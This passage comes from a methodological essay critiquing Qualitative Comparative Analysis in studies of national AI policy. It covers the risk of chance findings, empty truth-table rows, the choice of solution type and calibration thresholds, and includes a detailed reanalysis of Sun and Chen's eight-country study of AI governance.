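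Rohlfing answers the last argument well. Researchers use the truth table to find out which conditions are irrelevant. If they could do this reliably from their knowledge of the cases, they wouldn't need the table. Their knowledge is incomplete, so they do need it, and its sensitivity to chance therefore matters. Case knowledge can still help, for example through process tracing.

The argument about complete populations is more persuasive, but it only holds for a narrow kind of claim. Rohlfing's example is a study of all 66 EU constitutional decisions up to 2004. The EU went on making such decisions, so the 66 were a sample of a growing population. Existing AI laws are also a sample, because more countries pass them each year. Even for a complete population, it still makes sense to use a permutation test to check how likely the conditions and the outcome would be to line up this well if they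 were unrelated.

Most of the QCA studies of AI policy described earlier go beyond the narrow claim. Filgueiras and Khanal and colleagues make causal claims. QUT's advice to learn from culturally similar countries makes sense only if the pattern in 33 countries will hold for the government that follows the advice. Anyone who generalises in this way has to show that the pattern is more than an accident. The objection that QCA is not statistical inference is therefore a good defence of Ragin's modest description of the method, but not of these studies.

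### Studies of 8, 30 and 174 countries

With eight countries, four of which have an AI law, the strongest possible result is a combination of conditions that all four share and none of the others has. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 70, or 1.4%. If the researcher tested only four combinations, correcting for multiple tests raises it to 5.7%, above the usual 5% limit. A truth table of eight countries therefore can't rule out chance by itself unless theory singled out one or two combinations in advance. Researchers with so few countries have to rely on evidence from inside the cases, such as drafts and interviews.

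Thirty countries are enough for a useful test only if there are few conditions. Suppose half of the 30 have the outcome, and the outcome is unrelated to the conditions. The table shows how many rows would pass by chance on average, depending on how the countries are spread.

| How the 30 countries fill the rows | Rows in which all countries have the outcome | Rows in which at least 80% do |
|---|---|---|
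| 15 rows of two (four conditions) | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 6 rows of five (three conditions) | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| 3 rows of ten (two conditions) | 0.0003 | 0.08 |

A researcher should expect random data to produce three or four "routes" to the outcome if she uses four conditions with two countries per row, and about one if she uses three conditions with the common consistency threshold of 0.80. The results are hard to dismiss as chance only if she uses two conditions or requires near-perfect consistency in rows of five countries.

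In the study of 30 Chinese provinces, six adopted no AI plan. Whichever six they were, they could have appeared in at most six of the 13 occupied truth table rows, leaving at least seven with only adopters. QCA was therefore almost certain to produce some route to adoption.

The pattern may still reflect more than chance. All six provinces without a plan were among the 12 that were on neither of the two published routes. If Khanal and colleagues had fixed the routes beforehand, the probability of this happening by chance would be 0.16%. But they found the routes by searching the same data, and their four conditions allow 80 combinations and 3,160 pairs of combinations. A fair test would repeatedly shuffle the plans among the provinces and rerun the whole search each time. The data are public, so anyone could do this.

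With 174 countries, chance is a much smaller worry for any combination that many countries share. But permutation tests can't detect circularity or confounding by wealth, so Gürsoy's circular finding on AI readiness would pass any such test.

Large samples also need different settings. A frequency threshold of one or two lets in many rows that a few countries fill by chance, so the threshold should rise with the number of countries. Requiring perfect consistency becomes unwise, because a large data set probably contains some errors. In Arel-Bundock's simulations with 300 cases and a consistency threshold of 1, a single miscoded case made about 38% of QCA's claims false. A consistency threshold of 0.75 gave better results in large data sets.

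Galton's problem also affects permutation tests. Because the EU's members share one AI Act, a shuffle should move them together, which will usually raise the p-value. A study of eight countries that includes four EU members may have only five independent decisions. If two of the five produced a law, there are only ten ways to assign the two laws.

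## What can be concluded about combinations no country shows?

A truth table with *k* yes-or-no conditions has 2ᵏ rows, so six conditions produce 64 rows. A study of 30 countries leaves at least 34 of them empty, and usually more, because some countries share a row.

Traits also cluster in real countries. Rich countries tend to be democracies with strong universities, so a researcher who uses all three traits as conditions will find few countries with only one or two of them. The last column of the table shows the extreme case, in which each country has either all three traits or none.

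| Conditions | Rows | Average number of empty rows if 30 countries spread at random | Minimum number of empty rows if three conditions always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 32 | 12 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 | 40 | 48 |

Fatima and colleagues, for example, compare 34 national AI plans on five conditions, which allow 32 combinations. Even if the plans were spread at random across those combinations, about 11 combinations would have no country.

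Even a large sample can leave many combinations empty. Ragin and Sonnett (2004), in *Between Complexity and Parsimony*, describe a data set of 758 people who showed only 24 of 32 possible combinations, with 97% of them in 13. They call limited diversity the rule in social research, because inequality and history keep producing the same combinations. Some combinations will stay empty for legal or logical reasons. For instance, no EU member can lack a binding AI law, because the AI Act applies in all of them. Others are empty only because no government has tried them yet.

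### One empty row, two policy lessons

In an invented example, a researcher asks why some countries have a fast-growing AI industry (Y). Her three conditions are wealth (W), strong university research (R) and a national computing centre (C).

| Wealth (W) | Research (R) | Computing centre (C) | Countries | Growing AI industry (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4 | No |
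| Yes | No | No | 2 | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 | No |
| No | Yes | No | 2 | No |
| No | No | Yes | 1 | No |
| No | No | No | 5 | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0 | Unknown |

The five countries that succeeded are all rich, have strong research, and have a computing centre. Four others differ from them only in lacking a centre, and they failed, so the centre seems to matter. One country differs only in being poorer, and it also failed, so wealth seems to matter too. The same comparison can't be made for research, because no rich country with weak research has built a centre.

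If such a country would succeed, the formula is W·C → Y. If it would fail, the formula is W·R·C → Y. Suppose a rich oil exporter with weak universities is deciding whether to build a computing centre. The first formula suggests that it should build one, and the second that the money would be wasted unless it also strengthens its universities. All 20 countries fit both formulas perfectly, so neither consistency nor a permutation test can help the researcher choose between them.

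QCA's conservative solution is W·R·C. Assuming that the empty row would be a success shortens the formula to W·C, which is the parsimonious solution. The intermediate solution depends on what the researcher expects. If she expects strong research to help, she won't assume that a country would succeed without it, so her solution is also W·R·C.

### Theory-guided assumptions

Ragin and Sonnett defend the intermediate solution by distinguishing easy from difficult counterfactuals. An easy one adds a helpful condition to a combination that already produces the outcome. If countries with weak research had succeeded, a researcher could easily assume that similar countries with strong research would succeed too. A difficult one removes a helpful condition, such as by assuming that the five successful countries would have done as well without their universities. Ragin and Sonnett allow difficult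 counterfactuals but want a detailed argument for each.

Ragin and Sonnett illustrate the danger with Olav Schram Stokke's study of ten attempts to shame countries into obeying international fishing agreements. Stokke's five conditions have 32 possible combinations, and the ten attempts covered eight of them. According to the parsimonious solution, shaming works when compliance is not inconvenient, or when the target both needs future deals and faces political damage at home. This solution leaves out scientific advice, although the agreement's scientific advisers supported the critics in every successful attempt. Ragin and Sonnett argue that a researcher who knew the cases would have noticed this.

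Schneider and Wagemann turned this concern into a rule called enhanced standard analysis. If every case with the outcome has a certain condition, the researcher may not assume that an empty row without that condition would have the outcome. In Stokke's data, the parsimonious solution treats 16 empty rows as successes, and ten of them lack scientific support. Once the rule excludes those ten assumptions, both routes to success include scientific support.

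Cooper and Glaesser (2016), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity*, tested the rule by applying it to Stokke's failures as well as his successes. All five failures involved an inconvenient demand. The rule therefore implies that a convenient demand always succeeds, just as it implies that a demand without scientific support always fails. A convenient demand without scientific support would then have to both succeed and fail. The rule avoids this contradiction only if all eight combinations of this kind are impossible, yet it is easy to imagine critics without scientific support asking for a trivial change.

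The second test used an invented table with three conditions and two empty rows. The rule blocked every assumption about the empty rows, so QCA's standard algorithm could no longer reach a conclusion that the rule's own logic required.

Researchers could apply the rule only to necessary conditions that make theoretical sense. This would exclude many trivial ones, but it would not resolve the fishing example, where inconvenience makes as much sense as scientific advice. Cooper and Glaesser identify the underlying problem. If the empty rows could never contain a case, the researcher doesn't need to make assumptions about them. If they could, a future case might show that the condition was not necessary. Only one of the 16 possible rows without scientific support contained any cases, which is a weak basis for conclusions about the other 15.

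### The case for the parsimonious solution

Baumgartner's *Parsimony and Causality* starts from the principle that a cause must make a difference to its effect. Suppose every country with high income, strong left-wing parties and few foreign residents has a well-educated population. Then every such country with a blond prime minister also has a well-educated population, but the prime minister's hair does not cause education. A formula that keeps unnecessary conditions therefore can't be read as a list of causes. In the computing example, W·R·C includes research even though no comparison between countries shows that research matters.

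He tested the three solutions with an *inverse search*: he invented a causal structure, generated data from it and checked whether the method recovered the structure. In this structure, high income and a large native-born population each produce a high level of education. A large native-born population and strong unions each produce strong left-wing parties. Neither the parties nor the unions affect education. Only 8 of the 16 combinations of conditions can occur.

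The parsimonious solution contained exactly the two true causes of education, while the conservative solution included left-wing parties, or their absence, in every route. But the parsimonious solution depended on assumptions about six empty rows, five of which were impossible in the invented world. One of these described a country with a large native-born population but no strong left-wing parties. A researcher who accepted only plausible assumptions would have rejected those about the five impossible rows and kept irrelevant conditions in the formula.

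Baumgartner and Thiem then ran a series of inverse searches in *Often Trusted But Never (Properly) Tested*. They concluded that the parsimonious solution is correct and the other two are not, and urged researchers who use QCA for causal inference to abandon the other two immediately. Thiem (2022) adds in *Beyond the Facts* that these two often contradicted the true causal structure even under otherwise ideal conditions.

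Baumgartner and Thiem can hold that false assumptions lead to correct causes because, for them, W·C means only that the data show wealth and computing to make a difference. The two might still not be enough in a country with weak research. Ragin's side wants a formula to describe combinations that reliably go with the outcome, and Dușa (2022), in *Critical Tension*, insists that a solution should be as short as possible only if its combinations remain sufficient.

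In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis and robust sufficiency*, Baumgartner (2021) compared the solutions by both standards. He generated data from 1,000 random causal structures with five conditions, removed up to half of the possible combinations and, in some tests, added errors. He then checked whether each route in a solution would always lead to the outcome if the data were complete and free of errors. In the tests with yes-or-no data, 83% of the conservative solution's routes did so, compared with 63% of the parsimonious solution's.

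The ranking reversed when he also required that a route contain nothing superfluous. In error-free data, 75% of the parsimonious routes met this standard, compared with about 60% of the intermediate ones and 28% of the conservative ones. Correct theory helped little. The intermediate solution scored 60% when he supplied the true direction of every condition's effect and 58% when he assumed that every condition promoted the outcome. Once the data contained errors, even the parsimonious solution fell to 20%.

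Dușa's test favoured the intermediate solution, but according to Baumgartner it used only one causal structure and data without errors. Baumgartner's test is broader, although he had to devise his own definition of a reliable route and considered only random errors. His results suggest that the choice of solution should depend on its use. A researcher who wants to know which conditions matter, based on the cases, should look at the parsimonious solution. An adviser who wants a combination that a government can copy is safer with the conservative one, even if some of its conditions turn out to be unnecessary. W·C therefore does not give the oil exporter a reason to build the computing centre.

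### More cases, more errors

Collecting more cases fills some of the empty rows, but larger data sets usually contain more errors, a double bind that Arel-Bundock describes. In his simulations, he generated between 20 and 300 observations from a four-condition causal law used in Baumgartner and Thiem's tests.

When every combination the law allowed was equally common, just under 100 observations were enough to include them all. When some combinations were rarer than others, as they are among real countries, QCA typically needed more than 300 observations to recover the whole law, but the world has fewer than 200 countries. Half of the 199 published QCA studies that Arel-Bundock checked had fewer than 63 cases.

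The errors distorted the results most when the analysis required perfect consistency, which is the default in several software packages. With 300 observations, going from one error to three raised the share of false causal claims from about 38% to over 70%. Adding more correct observations did not lower these shares.

A single coding error can change the formula QCA produces. Suppose 40 countries share a row and all have an AI law, but a research assistant records one as having none. The row's consistency falls to 39/40, or 0.975. Under a threshold of 1, QCA treats the row as one that does not lead to a law and adds conditions to the formula to exclude it. Under a threshold of 0.75, the row would still count as leading to a law. But if only two countries share the row, the same mistake lowers its consistency to 0.5, which is below both thresholds. Rows in studies of AI policy are usually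 this small.

Arel-Bundock tested the parsimonious solution, and when QCA returned several candidates, he counted only the best. So the solution that Baumgartner and Thiem found correct performs badly when the data contain a few errors. Their result is a good reason to prefer that solution for identifying causes in clean data, but it doesn't make the causal claims in a study of 30 countries reliable.

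### Coincidence analysis

Baumgartner blames QCA's need for impossible assumptions on its standard algorithm, which engineers first used to simplify electrical circuits. The algorithm can drop a condition only by merging two rows that differ only in that condition, so if one of the rows is empty, the researcher must assume an outcome for it before the two can be merged.

His alternative, *coincidence analysis*, uses only the combinations that occur in the data. It tests whether a shorter formula would contradict any observed case. In the computing example, every rich country with a computing centre has a growing AI industry, so coincidence analysis drops research and returns W·C, without assuming anything about the empty row. On Cooper and Glaesser's invented table, it reaches the conclusion that enhanced standard analysis could not.

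This removes an awkward step but adds no information about the missing country. W·C has not been contradicted because no rich country with weak research has a computing centre. The oil exporter could still become the first exception.

The data may also fit several formulas. Cooper and Glaesser mention a second explanation of Stokke's ten cases, which keeps the route through convenience but replaces the combination of future deals and domestic costs with two other combinations. Every part of this second explanation is needed to account for the successes, so ruling out formulas with superfluous parts does not settle which explanation is right.

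De Souter (2024), in *Evaluating Boolean relationships in Configurational Comparative Methods*, treats errors and missing combinations as problems for both coincidence analysis and QCA. She points out that consistency leaves out countries without the combination. Suppose 25 of 30 countries have an AI strategy, including 17 of the 20 with a certain combination of conditions. The combination then has a respectable consistency of 0.85, but three of the five countries without a strategy also have the combination.

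De Souter proposes that researchers also calculate the share of countries without the outcome that lack the combination. Here it is two out of five, or 0.4, which is a clear warning. In her simulations, this measure and a similar one that complements coverage helped identify correct formulas. Both should be useful in AI policy research, where most countries in a sample often have the outcome. Like consistency, however, they can be calculated only from countries that exist.

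### Regression beyond the observed combinations

Regression also relies on assumptions about combinations no country shows. Ragin and Sonnett note that anyone who reports the effect of strong left-wing parties on welfare spending, with all else equal, is making a claim about hypothetical countries, such as a United States with a strong left-wing party. A truth table displays the missing combinations as empty rows, but a regression table lists coefficients without showing which combinations are missing, and the equation gives a prediction for any of them.

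For the 20 countries in the computing example, score each condition 1 if present and 0 if absent. An ordinary regression gives

*y* = −0.15 + 0.29W + 0.04R + 0.63C

where *y* is roughly the probability of a growing AI industry. For a rich country with weak research and a computing centre, the prediction is −0.15 + 0.29 + 0.63 = 0.77. The regression therefore favours building the centre, and its coefficient for research is close to zero. Yet the data contain no such country.

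The number comes from the assumption that each condition adds the same amount whatever the other conditions are. Two other equations fit the 20 countries better, and both fit them perfectly:

| Equation | Fit to the 20 countries | Prediction for the oil exporter |
|---|---|---|
| *y* = −0.15 + 0.29W + 0.04R + 0.63C | Imperfect | 0.77 |
| *y* = W × C | Perfect | 1 |
| *y* = W × R × C | Perfect | 0 |

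The usual 95% confidence interval around the first equation's prediction of 0.77 runs from 0.41 to 1.12, which excludes the 0 that the last equation predicts. The interval accounts for chance variation among countries but assumes that the first equation has the right form, so it does not reflect the disagreement between the equations.

Such gaps are harder to spot when the conditions are measured on a scale. A sample may include rich and poor countries, and countries with strong and weak universities, but no rich country with weak universities. Checking the range of each variable separately won't reveal the gap. Before using a regression to advise the oil exporter, a researcher should count the countries in the sample that resemble it on all three conditions. If there are none, she should report how far the prediction changes when she lets the conditions interact, which in this example is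 from 0 to 1.

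## Do results depend on where the thresholds are set?

Moving a crossover point can put a country in a different row of the truth table even though nothing about the country has changed. *Destined for Balance* (Sun and Chen, 2025) includes enough data on eight countries' AI governance to check how much this matters in a real study.

### How direct calibration works

For data on a continuous scale, most researchers use direct calibration, which Ragin, in *Fuzzy Sets*, explains with national income per head. To define the set of developed countries, he chose $20,000 as the anchor for full membership, $5,000 as the crossover point and $2,500 as the anchor for full non-membership. The software converts a country's income *x* into log-odds *L*:

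above the crossover: *L* = 3 × (*x* − crossover) / (full membership − crossover)

below the crossover: *L* = −3 × (crossover − *x*) / (crossover − full non-membership)

It then converts the log-odds into a score between 0 and 1:

membership = e^*L* / (1 + e^*L*)

A country at the crossover has log-odds of 0 and a membership of 0.5. Countries at the outer anchors have log-odds of 3 and −3, which correspond to memberships of about 0.95 and 0.05. The curve is almost flat beyond these anchors, so a country at $40,000 scores barely higher than one at $25,000.

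Turkey's income in Ragin's data is $2,980. Its log-odds of membership in the set of developed countries are −3 × 2,020/2,500 = −2.42, which gives a membership score of 0.08. For the set of "at least moderately developed" countries, Ragin lowered the anchors to $7,500, $2,500 and $1,000, and Turkey's score rose to 0.57. Both scores are correct because they measure membership in different sets.

The crossover matters far more than the other two anchors. Rutten (2025), in *A Handout for Getting Calibration Right*, calls QCA a threshold method because the truth table groups a country scoring 0.51 with one scoring 0.99 but separates it from one scoring 0.49.

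### Why anchors should come from outside the sample

Ragin compares calibration to the Celsius scale, whose 0 and 100 mark the points where water freezes and boils. Knowing only that today is warmer than average isn't enough to tell whether a pond will freeze. Rutten similarly argues that households are poor because they can't make ends meet, whichever half of the income distribution they fall in. He suggests the minimum wage as a crossover for poverty because the government set it independently of the researcher's sample.

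*Sets, set membership, and calibration* (Schneider and Wagemann, 2012) calls using the sample's own mean or median as a threshold a very common mistake. If a researcher drops one very rich country from the sample, the mean falls and other countries may be reclassified as "rich", although nothing about them has changed.

This advice is hard to follow in AI policy because "strong AI research" has no agreed standard comparable to the minimum wage. Ragin concedes that social scientists lack such standards for most concepts. Rutten accepts placing the crossover in a wide gap in the data, but as an inferior substitute. In *Avoiding Common Errors in QCA*, Rubinson, Gerrits and colleagues (2024) ask researchers who base thresholds on the distribution of the data to show this in the condition's name, such as "above-average family size".

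Methodologists disagree about how much a badly placed crossover distorts results. Schneider and Wagemann think critics exaggerate the problem, because only a narrow range of values is usually plausible and small changes within it rarely alter the results. They discuss a study of 19 rich countries that put the crossover for "many institutional veto points" in a gap between index values of 5.05 and 6.75. When they switched to direct calibration, Sweden's membership fell from 0.33 to 0.09, but no country crossed 0.5.

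When Krogslund and colleagues varied the anchors and thresholds in the three studies they reran, small changes often produced contradictory results. They also point out that in 2005 ten countries had a GDP per head within 10% of the world mean, and twelve were within 10% of the median. A researcher who used either value to separate rich from poor countries would put countries with similar GDP per head in different groups.

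Both sides can be right, because the risk depends on how many countries lie near the crossover. Four of the eight countries in Sun and Chen's study do.

### Eight countries and nine percentiles

Sun and Chen asked why some states centralise AI governance and others spread it among local governments, companies and researchers. Their conditions were high income, strong AI research and development (R&D) and high ethical risk. They measured ethical risk by the number of reported incidents and by gaps in internet access. The table gives their membership scores, with the raw values for R&D and decentralisation.

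| Country | High income | R&D (raw) | Strong R&D | High ethical risk | Decentralisation (raw) | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.00 | 0.993 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.490 | 0.88 |
| China | 0.83 | 0.425 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.768 | 0.97 |
| Germany | 1.00 | 0.133 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.278 | 0.69 |
| France | 1.00 | 0.078 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.154 | 0.52 |
| Singapore | 1.00 | 0.120 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.102 | 0.18 |
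| India | 0.33 | 0.046 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.102 | 0.18 |
| Brazil | 0.63 | 0.017 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.119 | 0.32 |
| Russia | 0.87 | 0.018 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.048 | 0.02 |

The study found one path to decentralised governance, combining high income with strong R&D, and two paths to centralised governance. One of these combines high income with weak R&D, and the other combines weak R&D with high ethical risk.

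COMPASSS, an international network of QCA researchers, asks authors in its *Reproduction checklist* (2020) to name the raw variable, its source and the calibration method for each set. Sun and Chen do this and also print the raw values, which deserves credit because it makes what follows possible.

The paper says that its R&D anchors separate "global leaders, emerging players, and innovation laggards", but doesn't explain how it set them. The anchors are 0.794, 0.099 and 0.017, which equal the 95th, 50th and 5th percentiles of the eight countries' own R&D values. The crossover, for example, is halfway between France and Singapore: (0.078 + 0.120)/2 = 0.099. The anchors for ethical risk and decentralisation match the same percentiles, so all nine values can be calculated from the sample.

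A median crossover counts half of the countries as members of a set, however high or low they all score. Sun and Chen chose states that are relatively advanced in AI, yet four of the eight had to count as weak in R&D. France would have counted as strong if they had compared it with seven countries that do little AI research.

Each country's score also depends on the other seven. If China were removed and the raw values stayed the same, Germany's membership in the decentralised set would rise from 0.69 to 0.82. With seven countries, the median is always one country's own value, so Brazil would score exactly 0.5 on decentralisation, France on R&D and Germany on ethical risk. QCA can't assign a country that scores 0.5 on a condition to any row, so France and Germany would drop out of the truth table. Brazil would stay in its row but count as neither centralised nor decentralised.

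For income, Sun and Chen used an outside standard, the World Bank's income groups. But they counted upper-middle-income countries as more in than out of the "high income" set, so seven of the eight countries belong to it. If the set had included only high-income countries, China would have been outside it, and the path through high income and strong R&D would not have covered China, the most decentralised country in the study.

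Rubinson and colleagues warn that a condition present in every case explains nothing, and income comes close to being such a condition. Sun and Chen report that income is necessary for decentralised governance, with a score of 0.96, but in their figures it also scores 0.85 as a necessary condition for centralised governance.

### The row with Germany and Singapore

The eight countries fall into five of the truth table's eight rows. Sun and Chen do not print the table, but their membership scores are enough to rebuild it.

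| Income | R&D | Ethical risk | Countries | Decentralised: consistency (PRI) | Centralised: consistency (PRI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | High | United States, China | 0.95 (0.92) | 0.36 (0.02) |
| High | Strong | Low | Germany, Singapore | 0.82 (0.64) | 0.67 (0.36) |
| High | Weak | Low | France, Russia | 0.57 (0.21) | 0.83 (0.70) |
| High | Weak | High | Brazil | 0.67 (0.23) | 0.90 (0.77) |
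| Low | Weak | High | India | 0.52 (0.18) | 0.90 (0.82) |

The path to decentralised governance leaves out ethical risk. For that, QCA has to merge the American and Chinese row with the German and Singaporean one, so both must count as leading to decentralisation. Sun and Chen required a consistency of at least 0.80 and a PRI of at least 0.65. These are the sums for the row with Germany and Singapore, where X is a country's membership in the row and Y its membership in the decentralised set:

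| Country | X | Y | min(X, Y) | min(X, Y, 1 − Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| China | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Germany | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| France | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Singapore | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| India | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Brazil | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Russia | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Sum** | **2.05** | | **1.68** | **1.01** |

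consistency = 1.68 / 2.05 = 0.82

PRI = (1.68 − 1.01) / (2.05 − 1.01) = 0.67 / 1.04 = 0.644

The row meets the consistency threshold, but its PRI of 0.644 is 0.006 below the PRI threshold. Rounding doesn't explain the shortfall. The two-decimal scores reproduce the published consistency of the whole path to six digits (2.91/3.38 = 0.860947), and calculating from the raw values without rounding also gives a PRI of 0.644. Under the stated rule, the row should not count as leading to decentralised governance, so the published path does not follow from the data.

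The miss of 0.006 matters because the two countries in the row have opposite outcomes. Germany is decentralised (0.69), and Singapore is one of the more centralised countries in the study (0.18). Much of the row's consistency comes from China, which contributes 0.47 of the 1.68 although it belongs to another row.

Sun and Chen call Singapore a deviant case and attribute its approach to a tradition of central planning. That may be right, but it leaves Germany as the only example of decentralisation with high income, strong R&D and low ethical risk.

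Three of the four countries with strong R&D are decentralised, but this may also be due to chance. If R&D and decentralisation were unrelated, at least three of the four would still be decentralised in 17 of the 70 possible arrangements, or 24%.

### A stricter consistency threshold

Rubinson and colleagues report that Ragin recommends a consistency threshold of at least 0.85, especially for data on countries and other large units. When Sun and Chen tried this value as a robustness test, the row with Germany and Singapore failed, and the path to decentralised governance also required high ethical risk. The path's coverage fell from 0.77 to 0.53 because only the United States and China remained on it. Applying the PRI threshold of 0.65 strictly has the same effect.

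Sun and Chen report this result and say that the shorter path "is not robust". In their abstract, they still present the shorter path as a finding and add that income and R&D outweigh ethical risk. At 0.85, ethical risk is part of the path, just as income and R&D are.

They also report that both paths to centralised governance remain under the stricter threshold, with exactly the same fit. The rebuilt truth table contradicts this. The row with France and Russia has a consistency of 2.625/3.145 = 0.835, so it should fail at 0.85. That would remove the path through high income and weak R&D, leaving only the path through weak R&D and high ethical risk, with India and Brazil on it. Coverage would fall from 0.86 to 0.48, and Russia, the most centralised of the eight, would be on no path.

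If the threshold applied to finished paths instead of rows, the path through high income and weak R&D would pass with a consistency of 0.859, but so would the path through high income and strong R&D, at 0.861. Neither way of applying the threshold produces both of the results that Sun and Chen report.

### Moving the crossover points

If Sun and Chen had set the R&D crossover at 0.125 instead of 0.099, Singapore, at 0.120, would no longer count as strong in R&D, and Germany would be the only country in the disputed row. The next table recalculates this row and the row with France and Russia for several crossover points. It keeps the outer anchors as published and rounds membership scores to two decimals, as they mostly do.

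| Crossover points | Countries with high income, strong R&D and low risk | Consistency with decentralised (PRI) | Consistency of the row with France and Russia with centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | Germany, Singapore | 0.82 (0.64) | 0.83 |
| R&D at 0.125 | Germany | 0.83 (0.67) | 0.80 |
| R&D at 0.28 | none | – | 0.72 |
| Decentralisation at 0.20 | Germany, Singapore | 0.76 (0.55) | 0.92 |
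| R&D at 0.125 and decentralisation at 0.20 | Germany | 0.79 (0.59) | 0.90 |

With the R&D crossover at 0.125, the path through high income and strong R&D passes both of Sun and Chen's thresholds. But the change weakens the path from high income and weak R&D to centralised governance, because it raises France's membership in the weak R&D row and France is not clearly centralised. The row's consistency falls to 0.7997, just under the threshold, but is 0.8000 if the scores are not rounded. The finding that high income and weak R&D lead to centralised governance would therefore depend on whether the scores are rounded.

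A researcher who followed Rutten's advice to look for gaps might set the threshold at 0.28, in the middle of the wide gap between Germany (0.133) and China (0.425). Only the United States and China would then count as having strong R&D. Both also have high ethical risk, so the researcher could no longer tell from these cases whether risk matters to their path.

A decentralisation threshold of 0.20 lies in the gap between France (0.154) and Germany (0.278). Using it makes the row with France and Russia much more consistent with centralised governance, but the consistency of the row with Germany and Singapore falls below 0.80.

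The last line of the table combines two of these changes. The three countries with strong R&D are now the same three that have decentralised governance, so the fit is perfect if countries are scored only yes or no. Yet the German row still fails, with a consistency of 0.79, mainly because Singapore keeps a membership of 0.47 in it. Rutten argues that researchers can often do without fuzzy scores, and this is a good example of why. Using them implies that we know how close Singapore is to having strong R&D, but the position of the crossover is a guess.

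None of these alternatives has a better foundation than the median, since they all come from the same eight values. But they affect Sun and Chen's policy advice as well as their formulas. Sun and Chen base their recommendation of a "balanced" approach to governance largely on the two deviant cases, Singapore and France. With the crossovers in the last line, both countries have weak R&D and centralised governance, so neither is deviant.

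### What the scores measure

Better thresholds would not help if the raw values measured the wrong thing. Sun and Chen rank China as having the most decentralised AI governance of the eight countries, followed by the United States. They combined the number of national AI strategies and laws, the number of local AI policies, a score for the involvement of companies, academics and civil society, and the numbers of open models, datasets and developer communities. The last three come from the AGILE index.

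Most of these indicators are counts, and Sun and Chen don't mention adjusting them for a country's size. China has more than thirty provincial-level governments that can issue AI policies. Singapore is a city-state and has none, so it would score low on local policies no matter how much power its government delegated.

The weighting probably makes this worse. Sun and Chen used the entropy method, which gives more weight to indicators that are spread more unevenly across the countries. An indicator on which all eight countries were equal would get no weight. Counts on which two countries far exceed the other six therefore tend to get the most weight.

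The R&D measure also favours countries with large AI industries, because it counts articles, patents, AI systems and supercomputers. Since a large industry raises both scores, strong R&D and "decentralised" governance can be correlated even if neither affects the other. The two measures also overlap, since an openly released Chinese model can count as an AI system in the R&D measure and as an open model in the governance measure.

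Sun and Chen can fairly reply that local experiments are a real part of Chinese governance, since Shanghai enacted the first provincial AI regulation in 2022 and the national plan gives the market a dominant role in choosing technical directions. But they define centralisation mainly by how much power the central authorities hold, and a count of policies and models does not measure power such as the Chinese regulator's control over which chatbots reach the public. Dividing the counts by population or by the number of local governments would be a simple check, and it could change the order of the countries more than moving any crossover point would.

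### Robustness protocols

Skaaning (2011), in *Assessing the Robustness of Crisp-set and Fuzzy-set QCA Results*, recommended testing results by varying the calibration, the minimum number of cases per truth table row and the consistency threshold. Greckhamer, Furnari and colleagues (2018), in *Studying configurations with qualitative comparative analysis*, add that researchers should publish the truth table along with these tests. If Sun and Chen had published theirs, readers could have seen the PRI of 0.644 without rebuilding the table.

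*A Robustness Test Protocol for Applied QCA* (Oana and Schneider 2021) gives the most complete procedure. It begins with the *sensitivity range*, the range over which a threshold or anchor can vary without changing the formula. For Sun and Chen's path to decentralised governance, the consistency threshold can vary from 0.68 to 0.81 if we set the PRI rule aside, so their choice of 0.80 is almost at the top of the range. For the two paths to centralised governance, the range is 0.68 to 0.83.

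The frequency threshold is already at its minimum of one country per row. Raising it to two would remove Brazil's and India's rows, which provide all the evidence for the path through weak R&D and high ethical risk. If the consistency threshold were also set at 0.85, no path to centralised governance would remain.

Next, Oana and Schneider compare the fit of the original formula with that of plausible alternatives. They call the overlap between these formulas the *robust core*. Here, the core of the path to decentralised governance is high income, strong R&D and high ethical risk. It has higher consistency than the published path (0.95 against 0.86) but lower coverage (0.53 against 0.77).

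Comparing the two consistency thresholds also shows which cases are robust. For decentralised governance, the United States and China are robust cases because they stay on the path at both thresholds, while Germany and Singapore are shaky because they are on it only at the lower one. For centralised governance, India and Brazil are robust, while Russia and France are shaky. If the results had been reported this way, readers would have known that the evidence for decentralisation comes from the two largest AI powers, and that the classification of half the sample could change with the threshold.

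A result can be robust to changes in the thresholds and still be wrong. The United States and China stay on their path partly because the count-based indicators put them so far ahead of the others, and no change of threshold will reveal a problem with those indicators.

Software has made the tests easier. In *ThS-QCA*, Toyoda (2026) presents a package that reruns an analysis over a grid of crossover points. Toyoda notes that fs/QCA, Ragin's own program, lacks this feature. Another package, qcaERT, also leaves out one case at a time, which is useful when percentile anchors make each country's score depend on the others.

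Toyoda treats changes along the grid as findings, since the conditions for moderate decentralisation may differ from those for extreme decentralisation. This is risky with eight countries, because a grid gives the researcher dozens of formulas to choose from and some will look convincing by chance. Krogslund and colleagues propose a safer order, in which researchers first show the results for all possible settings of the consistency and frequency thresholds, and only then use their knowledge of the cases to argue for one.

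## Do different country panels give the same answer?

If a result holds with different thresholds, the next check is whether researchers using other data find it too. Several groups have used panels, which follow the same countries over a number of years, to study whether European regulation reduced AI innovation. Most study the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. It limits how organisations may use personal data, which many AI developers need for training.

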